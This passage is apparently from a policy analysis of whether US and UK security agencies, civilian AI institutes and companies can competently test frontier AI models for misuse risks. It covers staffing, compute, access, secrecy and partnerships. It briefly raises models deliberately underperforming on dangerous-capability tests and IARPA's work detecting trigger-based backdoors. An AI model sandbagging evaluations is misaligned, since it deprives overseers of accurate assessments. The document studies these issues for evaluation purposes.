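The agencies' defenders can reply that forecasting is an intelligence analyst's job. Analysts learn to attach probabilities to their judgements, consider rival explanations and revise their views when new evidence arrives. Much of the data on AI trends is public, and so is METR's code. AI wrote almost all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, so a capable analyst could probably do similar work without years of training in machine learning.

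AI experts have also been wrong. On 14 January 2026, when the longest 50% time horizon was about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. By 5 March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra had judged her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Greenblatt's example from 2025 was an overestimate.

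Expertise did help Cotra interpret the new result. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the benchmark was nearly saturated and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An analyst who took the increase from five hours to 12 in two and a half months at face value would have calculated a doubling time of two months and forecast a time horizon of over 400 hours by December.

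The agencies' analysts could learn to avoid that mistake fairly quickly. Getting the companies' private evidence is harder, although an agency that can keep secrets might persuade them to share details they would not let METR publish. The agency would still need people who could tell an important training result from an ordinary one.

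## What machine learning capacity the security agencies have

An agency with excellent mathematicians could still assess models badly if it can't run the newest ones, can't get them from the companies or has had little practice testing them. There is a fair amount of public evidence about the NSA, but most of it concerns money, staff numbers and access to models, and very little concerns the quality of its tests.

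### The NSA's duties

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the White House, CISA and others. Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

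Developers cannot opt out of the NSA's judgement of a model, even if they decline to hand it over. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The White House had finished the framework for early access by the start of August and, according to Fortune (2026), does not plan to publish it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". It leaves out open-weight models, although the NSA can download and test those without permission.

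Designating a model as covered requires good elicitation. If scores on the NSA's benchmark depended on the setup as much as scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games do, a model could count as covered with one scaffold but not with another.

Three days after the order, Trump gave the NSA more work by signing NSPM-11, the memorandum on the government's own use of AI. The table lists the tasks in both documents that are most relevant to testing. In the table, DNI stands for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees all the US intelligence agencies.

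| Task | Main bodies | Deadline | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of hacking ability and threshold for covered models (order) | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August 2026 | Classified |
| Framework for early access to models (order) | Treasury, NSA, CISA | 1 August 2026 | None planned |
| Plan for more computing power, including an AI test range (NSPM-11) | White House science and budget offices, with the NSA and others | 3 September 2026 | Not required |
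| Partnerships with willing AI companies, which may include joint red-team exercises (NSPM-11) | Defense and Energy Departments, DNI, NSA | 3 October 2026 | Not required |
| Standard methods for testing national security AI (NSPM-11) | NSA, DNI | 3 October 2026 | "Where appropriate" |

The standard testing methods may help less with assessing misuse than their name suggests, because NSPM-11 is mainly concerned with whether the AI that soldiers and analysts depend on is reliable, secure and controllable. People who check that a translation model works in the field learn to run models and measure errors, but they have little reason to remove the model's refusals or work out what a hostile user could train it to do.

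The NSA received these duties without a clear budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the executive order relies on existing funds and leaves it unclear what resources agencies will have for technical work such as the benchmark.

### The NSA's staff

VandeHei gave the strongest public endorsement of the NSA's ability in December 2026, when he wrote that it is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models (probe them for dangers as an attacker would). He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, officials trust someone's assessments enough to overrule a company, though that trust may be misplaced. VandeHei gives no staff numbers and describes no tests. His claim that no other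 federal agency can do this work is also hard to reconcile with CAISI's published assessments.

The NSA has a very large technical staff to draw on. Its total staff is classified, but Defense One (2025) cites a fact sheet from Maryland, where the agency is based, that put it at 39,000. Many of those people intercept communications, translate, break codes or run the agency's systems. The NSA would have nearly 400 testers if 1% of its staff tested language models, and about 40 if 0.1% did. Nothing it has made public rules out either figure.

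The size of the unit that does the testing matters more. The NSA created its AI Security Center in 2023 to bring together its work on AI security. The center was to develop evaluation methods, among other things, according to an article on the website of the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. It now also has to build partnerships with AI companies and, according to Horizon, works with CAISI on evaluations. It also supplies most of the technical expertise for a task force that, The Decoder reports, is studying how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. All this work would badly overstretch a team of 40.

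The NSA's web page for the renamed unit, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, advertises "decades-long" expertise in AI. The claim is probably true, but much of the experience must be with older methods, because language models that can act as agents are only a few years old. That experience should still help, since people who have trained models to sort through intercepted messages already know how to handle large datasets and how to tell whether a model has learned something or only memorised it. They would have to learn about scaffolds, refusals and evaluation awareness.

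The NSA's red teams, which try to break into the government's own networks to find weaknesses, are better evidence of relevant skill. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said the NSA director had told him that Anthropic's Mythos had needed only hours to break into "almost all of our classified systems". According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), a journalist at The Economist relayed a US official's reply that Warner had misunderstood and that the model had been part of an authorised exercise against internal networks.

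Even on the official's account, NSA staff had used a frontier model for hacking on real networks, which is close to elicitation. Those networks are better targets than civilian testers can use, since UK AISI has to build simulated companies. But an assessment also requires counting the model's failed attempts, comparing scaffolds and finding out how a less skilled user would have done, and a red team has no reason to do any of this because it only needs to break in. The NSA may also have had help. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency.

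The NSA was losing people while these demands were growing. In April 2025 Trump dismissed its director, General Timothy Haugh. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the reason was unclear, though the activist Laura Loomer had accused him of disloyalty without providing evidence. An acting director was still in charge seven months later, but by June 2026 General Joshua Rudd was director.

The administration also ordered the NSA to cut 8% of its civilian employees, according to The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles*. The cuts cover 1,500 to 2,000 posts, from administrative staff to hackers, which implies a civilian workforce of roughly 19,000 to 25,000. In Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025), a person familiar with the agency says morale is depressed after several uniquely talented leaders left. An NSA spokesperson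 replied that the agency was "unwavering" in its missions. It was unclear how many core specialists remained.

In August 2025 the administration revoked the security clearance of Vinh Nguyen, a mathematician who was the NSA's chief data scientist, and he lost his job. Barnes and Haberman report that he had been working on AI projects for the agency, and that former officials thought his departure could set back the government's development of key technologies. According to The Daily Beast, the acting NSA director had asked for him to stay. An agency with thousands of technical staff can replace one mathematician's labour, but a senior person who can judge a team's AI work is harder to replace, because few such people have both a clearance and decades of experience.

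Official audits do not establish how much expertise the NSA lost. *Civilian Workforce* (2026), by the US government's audit office, GAO, found that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, cut its civilian workforce by more than 78,000 people in 2025, or about 10%. The law requires the department to analyse the effects of such cuts beforehand, but it did not do so consistently. Outsiders can hardly tell from the total which skills were lost.

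### Computing power and money

In the spring of 2026 the NSA could not run some of the models it most needed to test, at least on its classified networks. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reports that a shortage of these chips made it harder for the NSA, the CIA and other agencies to test or use those versions. Anthropic's Mythos, by contrast, could run on the previous generation of chips. The NSA also faced a legal obstacle, because OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department did not include it.

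The shortage did not prevent all testing. If a test contains no secrets, the agency can send it to a company's own servers, as civilian evaluators do. It cannot safely send questions that describe an unknown software flaw or the layout of a military network, though its domain knowledge is most valuable for those tests.

To fix the shortage, the White House approved a $9 billion request for the spy agencies, which Congress still had to pass. It also redirected another $800 million to buy computing capacity sooner. Even with the money, the agencies faced a long wait, because the companies that run their classified data centres cannot upgrade them quickly. These data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and follow stricter security rules.

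According to a September 2026 account, the NSA told lawmakers that it is spending billions of dollars on testing models this year. This suggests that the agency takes the work seriously, but is weak evidence that it does it well. Testing itself is fairly cheap. UK AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt in its largest published cyber tests, so a million attempts would cost about $10 million. Most of the NSA's spending must therefore go on something else, such as chips, secure buildings and licences. The agency can also use the same chips to search intercepted messages, so it is hard to say what share of the cost belongs to testing.

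Money also doesn't prevent the most common technical mistakes, such as testing a model with the wrong scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's runs with the standard setup cost more than those with the adapted one and scored lower. Money does help with newer models that keep improving as testers raise the token budget, but only if someone on the team knows to raise it.

Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) analysed federal AI contracts and found that spending was rising sharply and centred on the Defense Department, while the government's use of AI was still experimental.

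### The NSA's access to models

The NSA often gets new models before other agencies, but its access has depended on politics and company programmes. In April 2026 it was one of the few agencies with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA did not have the model, although its job is to protect the civilian networks that such a model might be used to attack.

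In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company withdrew its newest models, so parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. The official quoted by The Economist's journalist said the NSA's red teams had been using Mythos under Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for selected organisations, and no longer could. Other parts of the agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. The administration later lifted the controls.

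NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can cut off an AI system they depend on. In this case, the government's own decision caused the interruption. Even a few weeks without a model can hold up an evaluation, because a team that notices a suspiciously low score needs the model to rerun the test with a different scaffold.

In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that he did not disclose whether any company had given the NSA an unreleased system, and that his remarks did not establish that the early-access programme was fully operating. VandeHei's later account suggests that the agency was seeing unreleased models by the end of the year.

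"Access" can mean using a model through the company's service or running a copy inside a government facility. With an ordinary account, testers get the same refusals as any customer and may not see the model's full reasoning. The executive order does not specify whether the NSA should receive a version without safeguards or be allowed to fine-tune the model. Without at least one of these, even a skilled team would struggle to find out what the model could do for a determined attacker.

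### What secrecy hides

The NSA publishes warnings and advice about AI. In a joint advisory in September 2026, it accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. In October it joined CAISI and others in issuing guidance on handling AI-related incidents. The public pages of the NSA's AI center give no evaluation results. Under "frontier models", the agency's *News & Highlights* (2026) lists only the September advisory and the June statement by the Five Eyes partnership.

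Outsiders therefore can't find out how many people at the NSA test models, which models they have tested, what scaffolds and token budgets they use, or how often they have raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They also can't tell whether the benchmark is excellent or a set of hacking puzzles that every recent model solves.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. If the NSA published its test questions, developers could train on them, deliberately or not, and foreign states could learn which software flaws the agency knows about. The agency also has a history of being more advanced than it appears. In the 1970s it knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers that academics did not publish until about 1990.

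A hidden lead of that size is less likely in machine learning. Codebreaking in the 1970s needed mathematicians and computers that the NSA already had, whereas building a frontier model today takes enormous data centres and engineers who mostly work for companies. An agency with a much better secret model would also have had less reason to worry about losing Mythos 5. But a hidden lead in *testing* models is possible, because testing takes far fewer people and the NSA has unusually good targets to test them on.

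Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. When CAISI publishes a model's score, outsiders can compare it with scores from other evaluators. If the NSA does not share its result, a developer cannot point out an error in the test, such as a scaffold that was deleting the model's memory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* criticises the arrangement because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch errors.

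The federation proposes to bring in research centres that the government funds but does not run, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure facilities, work with the agencies concerned, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Bringing them in would add time to a review that may last only 30 days. It would also help only if the centres had people who were good at testing language models, which general experience with AI and cyber security projects does not guarantee.

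The NSA could give some evidence of its skill without revealing secrets by running a public hacking benchmark on an open-weight model, such as ExploitBench on GLM-5.2, and publishing its score and method. Civilian testers have reported scores of 21% and 24% for that model. An NSA score of 10% would give outsiders reason to doubt its elicitation, while a score of 40% would mean the civilian institutes could learn from it.

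### The weapons laboratories

The NNSA's three weapons laboratories have some of the best computers in government. Lawrence Livermore's El Capitan topped the world ranking of supercomputers in November 2024. Its more than 44,000 processors can run AI models as well as physics simulations. Horizon notes that the Energy Department's laboratories were the first to host frontier models in classified settings. In 2025 Los Alamos installed OpenAI reasoning models on Venado, a smaller machine, and moved Venado to a classified network for researchers from all three laboratories to use.

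The weapons laboratories had already run at least one company's models alongside their classified data by the time a chip shortage was holding up the NSA. But they cannot necessarily run every new model. Venado's chips are a generation older than the Grace Blackwell chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT needed in May 2026. El Capitan uses AMD processors, so a company whose software is written for Nvidia chips would have to adapt that software. El Capitan is also used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons, so misuse tests would have to compete for time on it.

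The laboratories have used machine learning for years, mostly for physics. A typical use is a surrogate model, a neural network trained on many runs of a slow simulation with different settings. The network can then estimate the result for new settings in a fraction of the time. Livermore used this approach for its fusion experiments. In December 2022, one of them became the first to release more energy than the lasers had delivered to the target. Before that test, Livermore's method had estimated the chance of success at more than 70%.

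Some of that skill carries over directly to language models. Someone who trains surrogate models knows how to run a job on thousands of processors, hold out data to check for memorisation, and put an error range on a prediction. These are most of the mechanical skills needed to fine-tune an open-weight model on weapons data. That fine-tuning is one of the harder parts of an assessment to do outside a classified laboratory.

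Other parts have no counterpart in physics. A surrogate model takes in a few dozen numbers, such as temperatures and pressures, and its builders can compare each output with a simulation. A researcher who has spent ten years on such models may never have read an agent's transcript. Reinforcement learning on long tasks, which OpenAI used in its worst-case test of gpt-oss, would also be new to many of these researchers. A good machine learning physicist could probably learn ordinary elicitation in some months with a skilled colleague's help, but a laboratory shouldn't assume that all its machine learning staff can already do it.

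The Genesis Mission may narrow this gap. The administration launched this Energy Department programme in November 2025 to speed up research by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI models. Since NSPM-11, White House policy has been to use it for national security missions as well. A team that builds a scaffold to help a model design a new battery material has to choose tools, write prompts, read transcripts and find out why the model got stuck. Testing whether the model could help design a nerve agent involves much the same work. The main difference is that the model might refuse the nerve agent task or deliberately underperform on it.

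There is also some evidence that the agencies have evaluated AI models. In 2024 Los Alamos, through its AI Risks Technical Assessment Group, announced a project with OpenAI to measure how much GPT-4o could help people with tasks in a biology laboratory. The NNSA has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since that year. These projects show that weapons scientists can take part in tests of language models, but both relied on a company as well as a laboratory, so it is unclear how well the scientists would do alone. Both also involved models that are now very old.

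Horizon considers the national laboratories plausible sites for classified evaluations because they have a large scientific workforce, secure facilities and earlier experience. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested the Energy Department as one possible host for tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If the laboratories do not get this work, the people who worked on the early tests will probably move to other projects, and their practical knowledge of models will quickly become outdated.

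Federal workforce figures are a poor guide to the weapons laboratories' strength because contractors operate the laboratories and employ most of their scientists. The American Institute of Physics reports that more than half of the people who left the Energy Department last year took an offer to resign in return for several months' pay. These departures may still have made the department worse at choosing and supervising the laboratories' work.

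### DARPA, IARPA and CISA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for high-risk military research. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that combined language models with older software-analysis tools to find and repair flaws in open-source programs. To run it, DARPA needed people who could plant realistic flaws, hide the answers and score the results automatically, which misuse assessors must also do. But universities and companies carry out most of the agency's projects, and its programme managers usually leave after a few years. DARPA can get a new test built, but it is not set up to assess every new model within 30 days.

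The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the intelligence agencies. Its TrojAI programme looked for ways to detect whether someone has secretly trained a model to behave in a particular way only when a certain trigger is present. That problem resembles the search for sandbagging, so the programme's researchers would be useful to an evaluator, but again most of them work outside IARPA.

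CISA seems to have the widest gap between its duties and its capacity. It shares responsibility for the benchmark with the Treasury and the NSA, and it also has to issue security directives to civilian agencies and help hospitals, banks and local utilities improve their defences. According to Horizon, it has lost about a third of its staff in a year, has had no recent Senate-confirmed director, and is on its third acting director. CISA knows a lot about how attackers get into water plants and hospitals, which could help make a benchmark realistic, but it is much less likely to have staff to spare for elicitation.

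### The British agencies

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, does much the same work as the NSA, and its National Cyber Security Centre advises the public and companies. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, has AI researchers as well as the country's main centre of chemical and biological defence, at Porton Down. Few organisations anywhere have both kinds of expertise, although the Laboratory's AI researchers and chemists may rarely work together. All three organisations, along with UK AISI and several universities, take part in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024.

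These agencies need less machine learning expertise of their own than the NSA does, because Britain made UK AISI, a civilian body, responsible for testing frontier models. They still have to understand UK AISI's results well enough to act on them and to make forecasts. As with the NSA, secrecy makes it impossible to count the people who can do this.

The National Cyber Security Centre publishes some of its forecasts, so outsiders can check them. In May 2025 it judged that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyberattacks more effective, but that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely before 2027. Eleven months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, and the forecast about automated attacks now looks too cautious.

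## How agencies draw on civilian institutes and AI companies

An agency that is short of people who can test models can supplement its own staff by working with a civilian institute, borrowing engineers from the company that built the model, or hiring an outside research centre. How much this helps depends on the partner's expertise and on what information the two may share.

### CAISI

CAISI, the security agencies' main civilian partner in the United States, has only roughly 30 staff, according to Gold's CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Even so, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI's technical talent is widely thought to be some of the strongest in Washington. Its best-known researcher was Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment.

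CAISI also has good access to models. In May it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had already renegotiated older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements allow tests before and after a model's release. An agency that works with CAISI can therefore benefit from CAISI's relationships with the leading American developers as well as its expertise.

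CAISI's budget for 2026 is about $15 million: $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. IFP, a Washington think tank that argues for more technical capacity in government, estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommends for it, or $26 million for a minimal version. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 of them if CAISI bought no computing power and hired no contractors. Computing accounts for less than $6 million of the $84 million, and most of the rest would be spent on people.

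The $84 million is IFP's rough estimate, based on talking to evaluation organisations and comparing staff numbers at similar bodies. But CAISI is clearly short of money for its work. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, in a request it prepared before Claude Mythos Preview came out. The NSA's reported spending on testing models this year is more than a hundred times CAISI's whole budget.

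CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce Department official said Fall's appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI still had no permanent director in November and that the head of NIST was doing both jobs.

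In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). CAISI has since published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and draft guidance on uplift studies. But both assessments are of Chinese models, so outsiders have little recent evidence of how well CAISI tests unreleased American ones.

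CAISI may also be losing some of the expertise that made it a useful partner. In mid-2026 Transformer still listed Christiano as CAISI's head of AI safety, but by the time of Gold's report he was a former adviser. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. They make up about a tenth of the staff, and probably a larger share of those who can lead a difficult evaluation.

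By November, the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics told ABC News that the administration might change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

### UK AISI

UK AISI is much larger than CAISI. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, which implies that it employs more than 90 people. ABC News puts its budget at eight times CAISI's, but counts only the $10 million that CAISI gets from Congress. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million a year, about what IFP recommends for CAISI.

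UK AISI can also pay more than most of the British civil service. Its 2025 advertisements for technical staff offered salaries from £65,000 to £145,000. That is roughly what CAISI can offer under the ordinary federal pay scale, and far less than a frontier AI company pays an experienced researcher.

UK AISI has produced much of the public research on elicitation and sandbagging, which is good evidence of its skill. The documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found in the models and none that CAISI found, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

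The institute has close links with the security agencies. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory to assess frontier AI and set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and in October 2026 the two bodies joined in announcing government measures against AI risks (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

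Officials who know about threats can therefore tell the testers what to look for, and the testers can explain their results to people who will act on them. UK AISI publishes many of its scores, but outsiders don't learn which intelligence shaped a test or whether the institute also ran a classified version.

Someone who has worked at both GCHQ and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) may be more useful than a formal agreement, because they know which questions the other side can answer. AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it depends on their goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow.

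Outside government, agencies can also turn to the AI companies' own teams and to METR.

### Ways of sharing the work

The agencies cannot freely share weapons secrets or intelligence, and the companies are unwilling to do so with their training methods or users' conversations. The arrangements in use or under discussion handle these limits on sharing in different ways.

| Arrangement | What the security side supplies | What the other side supplies | What stays hidden |
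|---|---|---|---|
| TRAINS taskforce (United States, since 2024) | Knowledge of threats, secure computers | CAISI's testing methods and contacts with companies | Most results from the public; secret questions from uncleared testers |
| Nuclear classifier (NNSA and Anthropic, 2025) | A list of warning signs | The model, the classifier and the user traffic | Weapons secrets from Anthropic; users' conversations from the NNSA |
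| Company engineers inside the NSA (reported in 2026) | Targets and classified networks | Skill with one company's model | Almost everything from the public |
| UK AISI with British defence and intelligence bodies | Knowledge of threats, some staff | Tests of frontier models | The intelligence behind a test |
| AI National Security Strategic Reserve (planned) | Problems to work on | Outside experts' time | Not yet clear |
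| Research centres as assessors (proposed) | The benchmark and the final decision | Technical staff and secure buildings | Probably the scores |

### The TRAINS taskforce

The US AI Safety Institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the NSA, the Defense Department's AI office, the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health among the first members. By May 2026, the taskforce included people from more than ten agencies. Members share expertise and equipment, and jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-team exercises.

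Suppose chemists at a weapons laboratory want to know whether a new model could help with a classified production step. They cannot send classified questions to CAISI's ordinary servers, but they can write harmless questions of similar difficulty. CAISI's engineers use these to find the best prompt, scaffold and token budget. The laboratory then runs the same setup on the classified questions inside its own network and tells CAISI only its general conclusion.

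The weak point of this arrangement is that CAISI's engineers cannot read the transcripts of the classified runs unless they have clearances. If the model scores much lower on the secret questions than on the harmless ones, the chemists have to work out for themselves whether it lacks the knowledge or a tool has failed. The arrangement therefore works much better if at least one experienced tester has a clearance, or if someone at the laboratory has learned to read transcripts.

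Some tests make little sense without both government and machine learning expertise. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Testers need to know the real secrets to distinguish them from plausible inventions. They also need people who understand models, because getting a model to reveal a secret may take hundreds of differently worded requests.

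CAISI also brings in companies, so the agencies can use Scale's chemistry benchmark without writing any of the questions. IFP suggests that agencies could also buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff free of charge, but regards both as stopgaps. IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks with departments that have the relevant experts.

Little about TRAINS's tests is public, so it is hard to tell how much the taskforce has done. Its future is also uncertain. NIST's announcement tied it to Biden's memorandum, which Trump rescinded a month after NIST last updated its account of the membership. Gold reports that the White House also barred CAISI, which chairs the taskforce, from interagency meetings at some point after early May. The taskforce can do little while that ban lasts. But NIST still assigns CAISI to develop and run evaluations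 with the defence, energy and intelligence bodies, and the NSA works with CAISI directly.

### The nuclear classifier

The best public example of an agency and a company combining their knowledge is a safeguard rather than an assessment. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories, in this case a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or arms control.

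Neither Anthropic nor the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) could have built the classifier alone. Anthropic could see what people asked Claude and knew how to train a classifier, but its staff could not know which technical details would help someone build a nuclear bomb. The NNSA had that knowledge, but it had no access to the conversations, and the law forbade it to share weapons secrets with people without clearances.

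Starting in 2024, NNSA experts questioned Claude models in a secure environment to find out what information the models could reveal. They then wrote a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, in terms general enough to share with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier. To protect users' privacy, the partners tested it on more than 300 invented prompts instead of real conversations.

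The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only 70 to 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%.

This matters because almost everyone who asks about nuclear physics is harmless. Suppose Claude has 100,000 harmless conversations on the subject and ten dangerous ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the harmless conversations will produce 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten real cases, so more than 99% of its warnings will be wrong.

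Anthropic found more false alarms when it began using the classifier on real traffic. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second step, in which a model summarised groups of related conversations, helped reviewers see that the flagged conversations were about the news. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red-teamers, who were sending harmful prompts and did not know it was running.

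The NNSA shared a useful judgement without revealing the secrets behind it. An agency could do the same in an assessment by giving a company or institute a marking scheme that rewards the right kind of answer without stating the answer. However, the NNSA has to rely largely on Anthropic's account of how the classifier performs on real users, because it does not see their conversations.

The method may work less well for other threats. Few people outside weapons programmes need the most dangerous nuclear details, so experts can distinguish them fairly clearly from other nuclear information. But attackers and defenders of computer networks ask many of the same questions, so a list of warning signs for hacking would flag many security engineers.

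### Company engineers inside the NSA

An agency can also bring in people who already know a model well. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA in June 2026 to adapt Mythos and support its use. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*, adds that it was unclear whether they took part in live operations or only customised the model and set it up. Both accounts rely on the same Financial Times report, which cited anonymous sources, and neither suggests that the engineers were assessing how dangerous Mythos would be if others used it.

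Getting a model to break into a foreign network takes much of the same work as elicitation, so NSA staff who worked beside the engineers for a few months could learn things that no published guide contains. The NSA could keep its targets secret from any engineers who only did the setup, and Anthropic would not have to explain how it trained the model.

What they learned would apply best to Anthropic's models, since a scaffold that suits one company's models may not suit another's. The NSA would therefore need similar help from OpenAI and Google, but it could not expect any from Z.ai, whose open-weight models are among the easiest for criminals to get.

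The arrangement is also fragile. When the engineers' presence became public, Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, the NSA's parent department, over the limits Anthropic wanted to place on the military's use of Claude. If either side had ended the arrangement, the NSA would have kept only what its own staff had learned.

### Outside experts and research centres

The Trump administration plans to create an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of leading experts from outside government. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 presents the reserve as part of an effort to strengthen the supply of talent. It does not specify how many experts the reserve will have, how much time they will give, or whether they may work on their employers' models.

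A member of an expert reserve who comes in for two days could notice that a test plan's token budget is too small. But running the test takes weeks of work on the agency's own systems, which a part-time member would probably struggle to do. Many of the people best qualified to join a reserve also work for AI companies or own shares in them. The US Army faced the same problem in June 2025, when it swore in four technology executives, including some from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, as part-time officers.

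The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use federally funded research centres avoids that conflict, because the centres' agreements with the government restrict their outside work. The Defense Department would designate qualified centres to assess models against the NSA's benchmark, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The proposal is based on FedRAMP, in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. Besides MITRE and Lincoln Laboratory, the candidates include Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

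The federation has no obvious financial stake in the proposal, but the centres would gain work from it. The centres would be more independent of AI developers than of the NSA. Most of the centres' money comes from the Defense Department, and the Center for Communications and Computing has done mathematical research for the NSA for decades. A centre could still catch a technical mistake such as a faulty scaffold, but it might be slower to tell a major customer that its whole benchmark was too easy.

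### The dispute over who should evaluate models

In June 2026, the week that Trump gave the NSA the leading role in assessing models' cyber abilities, OpenAI published a paper arguing that CAISI should lead evaluations instead. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, credited CAISI with the "sophisticated testing" the work requires. He also said that OpenAI and Anthropic had already shared information with CAISI and built a close relationship with it.

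This case assumes that skill with models and the companies' trust are the hardest things to acquire, and that CAISI can borrow knowledge of weapons and attacks from other agencies. The first assumption is plausible for hacking tests that involve no secrets. The second depends on whether the agencies will lend their experts and whether the White House will let CAISI meet them.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome. It knows CAISI well, and CAISI is small and cannot force the company to do anything. Lehane complained that companies did not know when a model would reach the NSA's threshold. A civilian evaluator would probably publish more of its criteria, which would make releases easier to plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless praised the president's executive order for getting "the balance right".

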